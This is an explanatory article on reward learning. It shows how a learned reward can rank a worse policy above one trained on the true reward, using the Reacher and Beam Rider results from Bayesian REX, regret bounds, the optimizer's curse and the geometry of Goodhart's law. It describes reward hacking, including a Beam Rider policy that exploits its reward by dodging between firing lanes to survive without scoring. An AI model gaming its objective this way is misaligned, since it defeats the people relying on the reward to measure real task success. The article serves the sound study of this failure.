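# Why a learned reward can rank a worse policy above one trained on the true reward, and what this means for trusting learned objectives

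## What does it mean for a learned reward to rank one policy above another?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so researchers fit one to human judgements and train the agent on that. Such a learned reward can score a policy that does the task badly higher than a policy trained on the reward that defines success, even when the learned reward agrees with nearly every human judgement held back to test it.

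### Policies, trajectories and returns

Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat as a first example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it illustrates the basic terms. The state is the agent's situation, here the temperature of the room. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here switching the heater on or off. The reward is a number that depends on the state and the action. In Lambert's example, it is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action for each state, or a probability for each action. For example, a policy could be to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return is the total reward over that trajectory, so a thermostat that keeps the room within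 the two-degree band for 80 steps out of 100 has a return of 80.

Because chance plays a part in most environments, and in many policies, the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. Its return is therefore usually an average:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over trajectories, s and a are the states and actions in order, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the formula uses the undiscounted total of the rewards.

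From here on, J(π) means the return under the true reward r, which defines success. It is also called task performance. Ĵ(π) is the same average with a learned reward r̂ in place of r. The policy behaves identically in both cases, and only the reward assigned to each step differs. A learned reward ranks policy π₁ above policy π₂ if Ĵ(π₁) is larger than Ĵ(π₂).

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

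In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the standard reference for learning a reward from people's choices, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a reward to every step so that the total rewards for the clips predicted the person's choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's current rewards and supplied new clips.

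What connects rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If R̂(A) is the sum of the learned rewards over clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R̂(A)) / [ exp(β R̂(A)) + exp(β R̂(B)) ]

β measures how closely the judge's choices follow the reward. The judge picks either clip with equal probability when β = 0, and almost always picks the clip with the higher sum when β is very large. Fitting the reward means finding the r̂ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. The fitted reward's preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons it orders correctly.

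If two clips have learned sums of 3 and 1 and β is 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that the judge prefers the first clip. Adding 10 to both sums leaves the gap at 2 and the probability at 0.88. The offset is therefore arbitrary, because no number of such choices could distinguish 3 and 1 from 13 and 11. Doubling the sums to 6 and 2 raises the probability to 0.98, but halving β brings it back to 0.88. Since β represents how sharp a person's judgement is, which is usually unknown, the scale is also a matter of convention.

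Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data and a known β, Bradley-Terry choices reveal the sizes of reward differences, because a judge errs more often when two clips are close in value. Choices without error reveal only the order of the clips, so multiplying the reward by any positive number would give the same choices. In practice, data are finite and the noise model is a guess.

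A learned return of 45 has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a game score of 45. We can compare two policies under the same learned reward, either by their order or after putting the rewards on a fixed scale. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) inferred a distribution of plausible rewards instead of a single one, and fixed the scale by holding the length of the reward's weight vector at 1.

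Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change how policies rank when their episodes differ in length, even though it leaves every comparison between clips of equal length unchanged. Suppose one policy finishes in 100 steps with an average reward of 0.5, for a return of 50, while another runs for 1,000 steps at −0.1, for a return of −100. Adding 1 to every step changes the returns to 150 and 900, so the second policy now ranks higher. A reward that is positive at every step in effect rewards the agent for staying alive, which *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a paper on imitation learning, describes as an implicit "survival bonus". According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, an algorithm need only get the sign of the reward right to succeed in some common test tasks. By default, the library does not allow several algorithms to train on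 episodes of variable length.

A learned reward can order trajectories correctly and still order policies incorrectly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a learned reward need only preserve the true ordering of responses to pick the best response to a prompt. That is correct, but a policy's return is an average over trajectories. Suppose one policy always produces a trajectory worth 2, and another produces trajectories worth 0 or 3 with equal chance, for an average of 1.5. A learned reward that squares these values orders every pair of trajectories correctly, so its preference accuracy is perfect. But its averages are 4 for the first policy and 4.5 for the second, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

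A reward can also be learned from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring what reward would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that many different rewards lead to the same demonstrations. Brown and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons by ranking the demonstrations from worse to better and fitting the reward to the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula.

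### Two policies under two rewards

The natural policies to compare are two trained by reinforcement learning, one on the true reward (the true-reward policy, πT) and one on the learned reward (the learned-reward policy, πL). Scoring both policies with both rewards gives four numbers. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports its experiments this way, and the table shows its figures for Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target.

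| | Return under the true reward | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| True-reward policy | J(πT) = −5.6 | Ĵ(πT) = 3.4 |
| Learned-reward policy | J(πL) = −42.7 | Ĵ(πL) = 45.0 |

Only comparisons down a column make sense, since the two rewards have different units. In the right-hand column the learned-reward policy comes out far ahead. In the left-hand column it is far behind, and it completed the task in 10% of attempts against 83% for the true-reward policy. This is a ranking reversal: a pair of policies that the learned reward and the true reward put in opposite order. Here

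Ĵ(πL) > Ĵ(πT) while J(πL) < J(πT).

The learned reward had a preference accuracy of 96.6% on comparisons it had not met in training.

Ĵ(πT), the learned reward's score for the policy that never trained on it, is the easiest entry to leave out. Without it, we can't tell whether the learned-reward policy πL behaves badly because the reward favours bad behaviour or because reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that scores well on it. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues criticise the usual practice of judging a reward by the policy it produces. Tien and colleagues use Ĵ(πT) to distinguish the two explanations. If the learned reward had scored πT above πL, training on it would have missed a higher-scoring policy. In their experiments it scored πL higher, so a failure of training could not account for the poor behaviour.

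A learned reward can also be wrong without reversing the order of any two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth 1 under the true reward. If a stand-in reward gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, which reverses the order of their true returns, 1 and 2. If the stand-in gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it is still wrong about the kitchen, but no two choices of rooms are reversed. Whether errors cause a reversal depends on how they add up over the situations each policy visits, because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by how often it collects them.

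### What a high learned score may mean

We should expect a learned reward to score πL above πT, because πL was trained to score well on it and πT was trained on the true reward instead. The ranking alone is consistent with three different situations.

One possible explanation is that the learned reward ranks the two policies wrongly, as in Reacher. The policy trained on the learned reward earns that reward without doing the task.

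Another possibility is that training on the true reward fell short. A particular algorithm with a particular amount of training may not find the best policy available, and a learned reward may be easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks, agents trained on a learned reward did better by the true reward than agents trained on the true reward directly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that certain errors in a reward speed up progress on the true one. If the policy trained on the learned reward is better by the true reward, then ranking it higher is correct.

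The scores may also cover different horizons or conditions. One policy may have run for longer or from different starting points, or the learned score may cover only the opening of a game while the true score covers the whole game. When Brown and colleagues scored human play of Space Invaders, players who hid or missed on purpose scored higher than some who shot aliens, apparently because they survived longer. After the researchers cut all the recordings to the same length, the three best demonstrations ranked in the top three.

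The left-hand column of the table distinguishes these cases if all four numbers come from the same episodes. If J(πL) is below J(πT), the learned reward has misranked the pair. If J(πL) is above J(πT), training on the true reward did not reach the highest possible true return. If the episodes differ, neither conclusion is safe without scoring both policies again on the same episodes.

### Where the true reward comes from

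In a benchmark, the "ground truth" is a reward that the designers have fixed in advance, such as the score in an Atari game or a formula for the distance between a robot's hand and its target. Researchers hide this reward from the agent, often use it in place of a human judge to generate the preference labels, and use it at the end to compute J. It is true by stipulation, so it can be the wrong measure for a different task. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent in the racing game Enduro to keep level with the other cars, whereas the game's score rewards overtaking.

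Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with the learned one, because people learn a reward when they cannot write one down. They can check it only against further human judgement. For tasks of this kind, Christiano and colleagues could only watch the agent and judge how well it met the goal. Gleave and colleagues mention a partial remedy, fitting a second reward to a much larger set of human data and treating that as the truth. Even where a computer can check the answer, the check is often incomplete. Shang and colleagues note that rewards for mathematical problems usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that rewards for program code rely on unit tests, which cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

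### When the policy is a language model

Everything above also applies to language models. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), each action instead adds one token, a word or part of a word, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward model scores only the finished text and every earlier reward is zero, so the undiscounted return is the score of the response. In both versions, the response is the trajectory and Ĵ is the model's average score over a set of prompts.

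In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public preference dataset, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions can change. The human judge prefers the second answer.

Here the arbitrary offset can differ between prompts, because judges compare responses to the same prompt. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. If two models answer the same prompts, these constants shift their average scores by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Average scores from different sets of prompts are not comparable. Training also usually subtracts a penalty from the learned reward for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning,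 so πL is a compromise between scoring highly and staying close to that model. Where no one can compute the true reward, no one can train on it either, so the true-reward policy's row and the left-hand column of the table are both empty.

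## What did the Beam Rider comparison show?

In the Atari game Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships and dodges their fire. Brown and colleagues trained policies for this game on either the score, which is the true reward, or a learned reward. In an appendix to their paper, they compared the policies over the same 2,000 steps. The learned reward ranked a policy that scored 649 points above a true-reward policy that scored 2,135. Their cautious estimate of each policy's return, which they proposed as a way to detect reward hacking, gave the same wrong order.

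### How Bayesian REX works

These figures come from Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), which samples thousands of plausible reward functions. Researchers can then see how much a policy's return depends on which one is right.

The data are 12 recordings of an agent playing Beam Rider. Earlier researchers trained the agent on the game score and saved it at intervals, so the play ranges from poor to passable. The best recording scored 1,332 points and the average was 686. Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by score, so the rankings contained no human mistakes. This gave 66 pairs, each with a better and a worse recording. They then masked the score, the remaining lives and the level number in the images, so that the learned reward could not be based directly on those numbers.

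Next, a neural network learns to summarise the screen. It takes four successive frames and produces 64 numbers, called features and written φ(s). The network trains on five tasks at once:

- identifying which of two clips comes from the better recording
- identifying the action that led from one state to the next
- predicting the features that follow an action
- estimating how many steps separate two states
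- reconstructing the image

The last four tasks need no rankings. Brown and colleagues added them because features trained on so few rankings might fit those rankings closely but miss what matters for the true reward. In Beam Rider, policies trained on the resulting rewards scored roughly 5,500 to 5,900 points when the features were trained on all five tasks, about 3,800 to 4,300 with the ranking task alone, and under 200 with only the other four.

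The researchers then freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

r̂(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆₄φ₆₄(s)

Only the 64 weights in w remain unknown. If Φ(τ) is the sum of the features over a whole recording τ, the learned return of that recording is w · Φ(τ). The Bradley-Terry formula, with β set to 1, then gives the probability of the rankings under any choice of weights:

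P(w | rankings) ∝ P(w) × ∏ exp(w · Φ(better)) / [ exp(w · Φ(better)) + exp(w · Φ(worse)) ]

The product runs over the 66 pairs. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over rewards given the data. P(w) is the prior, which here rules out any weights that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative return and treats the rest as equally likely.

Nobody can list every possible w, so the method samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk. Each step proposes new weights by changing the current ones slightly at random and rescaling them to length 1. If the new weights are more probable than the current ones, the walk moves to them. If they are, say, 0.3 times as probable, it moves with a 30% chance and otherwise stays. In the long run, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and colleagues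 ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, leaving about 9,750 sampled rewards. The walk is fast because each recording passes through the network only once. A laptop can generate 100,000 rewards in about five minutes, whereas older Bayesian methods needed more than ten hours of reinforcement learning to produce one.

### From sampled rewards to two scores

To evaluate a policy π, the researchers run it 100 times, add up the features over each run and average the totals. This gives Φ(π), a list of 64 numbers. Each sampled reward has a weight vector wᵢ, and the policy's return under that reward is wᵢ · Φ(π). If the weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W, then WΦ(π) gives the returns under all the sampled rewards without running the policy again.

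Two numbers summarise these returns. One is the posterior mean, which is the average of the returns. Because each return is linear in the weights, the posterior mean equals the return Ĵ(π) under a single reward whose weights are the average of the sampled weights.

The 5% lower bound is the return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. With 9,750 samples, it is roughly the 488th lowest return.

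These two numbers can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy returns 50 under 90% of the sampled rewards and −200 under the other 10%, while a second policy returns 20 under all of them. The first policy has the higher mean, 25 compared with 20, but its lower bound is −200, while the second's is 20. A policy that looks good only if certain doubtful rewards are correct will therefore have a poor lower bound. The bound reflects only how much the policy's return varies across the sampled rewards, not bad luck during play, because Φ(π) has already averaged over the runs.

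### Three policies over 2,000 steps

Brown and colleagues compared three policies. They trained the true-reward policy on the game score and the learned-reward policy on the most probable reward in the posterior, which is similar but not identical to the average reward. The third policy came from an earlier version of Bayesian REX that lacked some of the extra training tasks. It exploited that version's reward by repeatedly pressing left and right, which kept the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time.

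The researchers cut every run to its first 2,000 steps and obtained these figures:

| Policy | Posterior mean | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward policy | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Learned-reward policy | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Reward-hacking policy | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

In the first two rows, the posterior mean ranks the policies in the wrong order. The learned-reward policy has nearly twice the true-reward policy's mean but less than a third of its game score. The lower bound is also about twice as high for the learned-reward policy, whose bound of 38.1 is above even the true-reward policy's mean of 36.7. Someone who chose by the mean without seeing the game scores would pick the worse policy, and checking the lower bound would seem to confirm the choice.

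Longer survival can't directly explain the gap, because all three policies ran for 2,000 steps and a fixed bonus per step would add the same amount to each policy's total. The learned-reward policy must have spent its time in states that score higher under the sampled rewards. It averaged about 0.034 of learned reward per step, compared with 0.018 for the true-reward policy.

In one recording, a person playing well scored 1,092 points in 1,000 steps, almost exactly the true-reward policy's rate, and had a posterior mean of 12.4, or about 0.012 per step. If the appendix uses the same sampled rewards throughout, the learned-reward policy earned nearly three times as much learned reward per step as this player while scoring points less than a third as fast. Yet the posterior ranked four human recordings of Beam Rider correctly, including one in which the player moved and fired but tried not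 to hit anything. The learned reward reflected something about good play, but not enough to rank the two trained policies correctly.

Both measures correctly ranked the reward-hacking policy last, but this was an easier test. The hacking policy had learned to exploit an earlier reward rather than the one now used to score it, whereas the learned-reward policy had trained on a reward from the posterior in use. The cut at 2,000 steps also removed the hacking policy's main advantage, which was surviving longer. At its rate of 0.0144 per step, it would reach a posterior mean of 57.6 after 4,000 steps, the same mean Brown and colleagues report for whole games by one of their partly trained policies, which scored 2,587 points. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that both figures come from the same posterior.

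### Which policy is worse over a whole game?

The true scores in the table cover only the opening of the game. Elsewhere in the appendix, Brown and colleagues give whole-game results for two policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards, one on the most probable reward and one on the average reward. They also report on four checkpoints, which are policies saved at different stages of training on the game score. Checkpoint D is the best of these. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures by dividing the average score by the average number of steps.

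| Policy | Part of game | True score | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward policy | Opening | 2,135.2 | 2,000 | 1.07 |
| Learned-reward policy (most probable reward) | Opening | 649.4 | 2,000 | 0.32 |
| Learned-reward policy (most probable reward) | Whole game | 5,283.0 | 11,033 | 0.48 |
| Policy trained on the average reward | Whole game | 5,736.8 | 9,496 | 0.60 |
| Checkpoint D | Whole game | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 0.87 |

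The learned-reward policy scores more slowly than checkpoint D but survives longer, and it collects about twice as many points over a whole game. It also seems to score faster after the opening, since subtracting the first 2,000 steps from the whole-game figures leaves about 0.51 points per step for the rest.

Brown and colleagues do not report the true-reward policy's score over a whole game, so we don't know whether the learned-reward policy beats it there. If the true-reward policy kept scoring at its opening rate, it would need to survive for about 5,000 steps to match the learned-reward policy's 5,283 points. Checkpoint D lasted about 3,000 steps on average, but they do not specify how long the true-reward policy trained or whether it is checkpoint D. If it is, the learned-reward policy plays better over a whole game, and ranking it first is a mistake only for the opening.

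"Worse" here means only that the policy scored fewer points in the first 2,000 steps. The test is fair because both rewards score the same stretch of play, and the learned reward did reverse the true ranking there. But this does not establish that the learned reward ranked the worse policy higher for the game as people normally play it, where the final score counts.

A high whole-game score is also weak evidence that the learned reward captures the aim of the game. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, describes an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step and nothing extra for shooting. In the best of three training runs, it averaged 5,583.5 points in Beam Rider, about the same as the Bayesian REX policies. An agent that learns to survive by playing will hit many enemies. But survival does not guarantee points,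 since a policy that never acts can last until the emulator's time limit and score nothing.

### A reversal over whole games

An earlier version of the method also produced a reversal, this time over complete episodes, so the result does not depend on where the game is cut off. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) trained the features on the ranking task alone. Their checkpoint D averaged 2,618.5 points, with a posterior mean of 20.7 and a lower bound of 9.6. The policy trained on the average reward scored only 878.7 points, but its posterior mean was 97.4 and its lower bound 61.2. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 1,842.6 points, with a mean of 76.7 and a lower bound of 46.5. Both learned-reward policies ranked far above checkpoint D even though it outscored them in the game, and the lower bounds again gave the same ranking as the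 means.

In Beam Rider, longer survival does account for much of the gap in posterior mean. The policy trained on the average reward lasted 8,228 steps, 2.8 times as long as checkpoint D's 2,963. It also earned about 1.7 times as much learned reward per step. Multiplied, these factors give the full 4.7-fold difference. Even if both policies had survived equally long and kept their average rates, the learned reward would still have ranked them wrongly.

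Adding the other training tasks helped substantially. Policies trained on the later rewards scored more than 5,000 points in a whole game, well above checkpoint D, so ranking them above it would be correct. However, the reversal in the opening remained. The two results come from the same research group, game and 12 recordings, so they are not independent, but they show that the 2020 result was not the only one of its kind.

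### How much weight the comparison can bear

The 2020 comparison is a single result from one game. Brown and colleagues report one policy of each kind and no spread for the figures, so we can't tell whether a second training run would give the same order. They also don't report the share of sampled rewards that ranked the learned-reward policy above the true-reward policy. We can't work out that share from the two lower bounds, because each bound comes from a separate list of returns, and the sampled reward at the 5% mark may differ between the two policies.

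The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In the main results, the policy trained on the average reward scores 5,504.7 points in Beam Rider and the one trained on the most probable reward scores 5,870.3, but two appendix tables swap these labels. The appendix tables are probably wrong, because a separate evaluation in the same paper matches the main results for the racing game Enduro, where the two policies differ widely, and Brown keeps the main labels in the dissertation. The swap hardly matters for Beam Rider, because the scores vary by about 2,000 points from game to game over 30 games, so the 366-point gap could easily be chance. Another appendix table lists the same whole-game scores as the table above but with average lengths of 1,380 and 708 steps, which are hard to reconcile with a comparison in which every run lasted 2,000 steps.

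The largest gap in the comparison is that the cause of the result is unexplained. Brown and colleagues note that the learned-reward policy received the higher mean and the higher bound despite its lower score, but they did not examine which features earned it the extra reward. They also did not add one of its runs to the ranked recordings and sample the weights again, although they did this for other policies in Breakout and Seaquest. The dissertation moves the comparison from the appendix to the main text but does not add an explanation.

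## Why does optimising a learned reward tend to reverse the ranking?

Nobody has explained the Beam Rider reversal in terms of the game. Part of the explanation needs no knowledge of the game, though, because it follows from how the two policies are chosen. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest learned return among all available policies, and let π* be the one with the highest true return. Then, by definition,

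Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) and J(π*) ≥ J(π̂).

If each policy is the best under the reward it was trained on, the learned and true rewards rank the two policies in opposite order unless the policies tie under at least one reward. They tie, for example, when one policy is the best under both rewards.

A learned reward scores its own optimum highest, but this is no evidence that the policy is good. A result supports a policy only if we would have been less likely to see it had the policy been bad, and we would see this result whatever reward we had fitted, even one made of random numbers. The learned reward's ranking of policies that weren't trained on it can be evidence, because that ranking could have come out either way.

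### How much the learned optimum can lose

The same definitions limit the damage. Let e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) be the learned reward's error on a policy, with both returns in the same units. Rearranging the terms gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ e(π̂) − e(π*) ] − [ Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*) ]

The left-hand side is the regret, the true return lost by using π̂ instead of the best policy. The last bracket is the learned optimum's lead under the learned reward, which can't be negative. Dropping it leaves

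J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*)

The regret is therefore at most the difference between the errors on the two policies. If the learned reward is 50 points too high on both, the errors cancel and π̂ does no worse than π*. It can do worse only if the learned reward overrates π̂ by more than it overrates π*. Maximising Ĵ makes this more likely because it favours policies that the learned reward overrates.

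The bound doesn't include the average error over the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Liu, Shi and Sun, makes the same point about language models. The loss that matters is at the response that optimisation selects, which may have been rare or absent in the data.

### A reward that gets every training pair right

Suppose an agent plays a shooting game, and we record how many enemies it hits and how long it survives. The true reward is the number of hits. The learned reward is half the hits plus half the survival time. We train the learned reward on three episodes, then score three new policies.

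| | Hits (true return) | Survival | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episode 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Training episode 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Training episode 3 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Policy A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Policy B | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Policy C (idle) | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The learned reward has perfect preference accuracy on the three training pairs. But it ranks the new policies C, B, A, while the true order is A, B, C, so it puts the policy that never hits anything first.

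The errors are 10 − 0 = 10 for policy C and 7 − 10 = −3 for policy A, so the bound allows a regret of up to 10 − (−3) = 13. The actual regret is 10 hits, and the remaining 3 points are C's lead under the learned reward.

More comparisons between the same episodes would not help. In the training data, each extra hit comes with exactly 1.5 extra units of survival, so the data can't show which of the two matters. A reward that gives each a weight of 0.4 produces the same reward differences between training episodes as the true reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices for both. But this reward also ranks the idle policy first. Long survival is a sign of good play in the training data, but optimisation finds a policy that survives for a long time without playing well.

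### When training stops short

Reinforcement learning rarely finds the exact maximum of either reward. Suppose the learned-reward policy πL falls short of the highest possible learned return by at most δ̂, and the true-reward policy πT falls short of the highest true return by at most δ. Then the definitions guarantee only that

Ĵ(πT) − Ĵ(πL) ≤ δ̂ and J(πL) − J(πT) ≤ δ.

A reversal is now likely but not guaranteed. In the shooting game, training on the true reward might stall at 5 hits and a survival of 8, while training on the learned reward stops at policy B. Both rewards then rank B higher, so there is no reversal. The bound also loosens slightly, since πL's true return can be lower than πT's by up to e(πL) − e(πT) + δ̂.

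Stopping short can even help. Policy B has a lower learned return than policy C, but it hits six enemies and C hits none.

Developers of language models usually limit how far they optimise the learned reward by deliberately penalising the model for drifting from its original version. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a number λ that controls how far training can go. The policy that maximises the expected learned reward minus this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r̂/λ), where r̂ is the response's learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

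*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses this formula to derive the exact gap in true reward between a model trained on the true reward and one trained on a learned reward. The second model's probability for each response is the first model's probability multiplied by exp(error/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The error is the response's learned reward minus its true reward.

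Suppose a model gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9% and a flawed one 1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The learned reward is correct for the first two but gives the flawed response a 2.

| Penalty λ | Share of flawed responses after training on the learned reward | True return after training on the learned reward | True return after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
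| Before training | 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.14 | 0.84 |

When the penalty is strong, training on the learned reward works almost as well as training on the true one, because the flawed response is too rare to matter and the model mostly learns to give more good responses. As the penalty weakens, the factor on the flawed response grows from about 7 to 55 to 2,981, because halving λ squares it. The true return first rises and then falls, although the learned reward never changes.

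Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the gap as growing exponentially as the error grows or λ shrinks. The factor exp(error/λ) does grow this way, but the gap itself has to level off because the true return can't exceed 1 here. Their formula also assumes that training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. In their experiments, three common training algorithms fell well short of that trade-off. Best-of-N, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, came close. They did not measure the loss from a flawed reward in those experiments, so their result about that loss rests on the proof.

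### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Best-of-N shows another cause of reversals. Suppose K policies are equally good, and each policy's score is its true value plus a random error. The policy with the highest score then tends to be one with a large positive error.

If the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the largest error averages about 1.54 among 10 policies, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. These values come from an exact integral that the mathematician John D. Cook gives on his website. Each policy's error averages zero, so the bias comes from choosing the highest score.

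*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the study of business decisions, where the chosen project tends to fall short of its estimated value. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 (not 0.22) when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

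A score that is good at comparing pairs of policies can still be bad at finding the best of many. Suppose 100 policies have a true value of 0 and one has a true value of 2, again with standard normal errors. The better policy outscores any given one of the others 92% of the time. But it gets the highest score of all 101 only about 32% of the time, so a worse policy usually comes first. Held-out comparisons measure something like the 92% figure, although optimisation depends on something closer to the 32%.

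Reinforcement learning doesn't score a list of separate policies, so K has no exact counterpart. Similar policies also visit similar states and share much of their error, so there are fewer independent errors to select from. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives a general bound that the average of the largest of K normal errors is at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations, even if the errors are correlated. The bound is about 3.7 for a thousand policies and 5.3 for a million. If errors were purely random and normal, a much wider search would therefore do only a little more harm.

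Errors in a learned reward can also be systematic. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case with no noise and unlimited data. The choice is a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The benefit rises linearly from zero to a peak just below the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. The model fitted to the data is a straight line through the origin.

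Suppose the true benefit peaks at 100, at a dose of 0.99. Below that dose, the fitted line is never off by more than about 1.5 points, and over the whole range it correctly orders 99% of randomly chosen pairs of doses. Since the line always rises, it ranks a dose of 1 highest, predicting a benefit of 99.5 when the true benefit is zero. All of the serious error is in the top hundredth of the range, and optimising the line selects a dose from there.

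Checking the choice with a second line fitted to fresh data wouldn't help, because the second line would be the same as the first. The error comes from the form of the model, which can't represent the drop. In the example with random errors, fresh and independent scores would help, because they would show that the winner had been lucky.

The drop is artificially steep, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, but they found a similar effect in a more realistic simulation. Real programmes use fitted models to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. The researchers simulated this problem so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method, which uses fitted models both to choose the assignment and to evaluate it, still produced an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real data range from 22% to 75%. A gain of that size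 could therefore appear without any real improvement when the same kind of model picks the assignment and measures the result. The published gains may still be real, and one of the teams that published them has since developed estimates that don't depend on a fitted model.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a policy is trained on a learned reward, the law predicts that the true return will rise at first and later fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a geometric picture of all possible policies.

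They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions, each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. Together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

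In this picture, a reward is a direction, and a policy's return is how far the policy lies in that direction. The natural measure of disagreement between two rewards is the angle between their directions, after removing any part of either reward that adds the same return to every policy. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

If a policy starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the learned return fastest, the true return also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and must follow it. Moving along the face still raises the learned return, but it may lower the true return.

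The shooting game gives a flat version of this, with hits and survival as the two coordinates. The corners are policies A, B and C and a poor player with 1 hit and a survival of 2. An agent can reach any point between them by choosing at random which policy to follow in each episode. The true reward points towards more hits. The learned reward points halfway between hits and survival, 45 degrees away. Starting from 3 hits and a survival of 5, the path of steepest ascent goes as follows:

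| Point on the path | Hits (true return) | Survival | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Path meets the edge between A and B | 7.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Policy B | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Policy C | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The true return more than doubles before the path reaches an edge, then falls to zero. Someone who watched only the first part would conclude that the learned reward works. Stopping at the edge would have kept most of the gain, and Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this idea.

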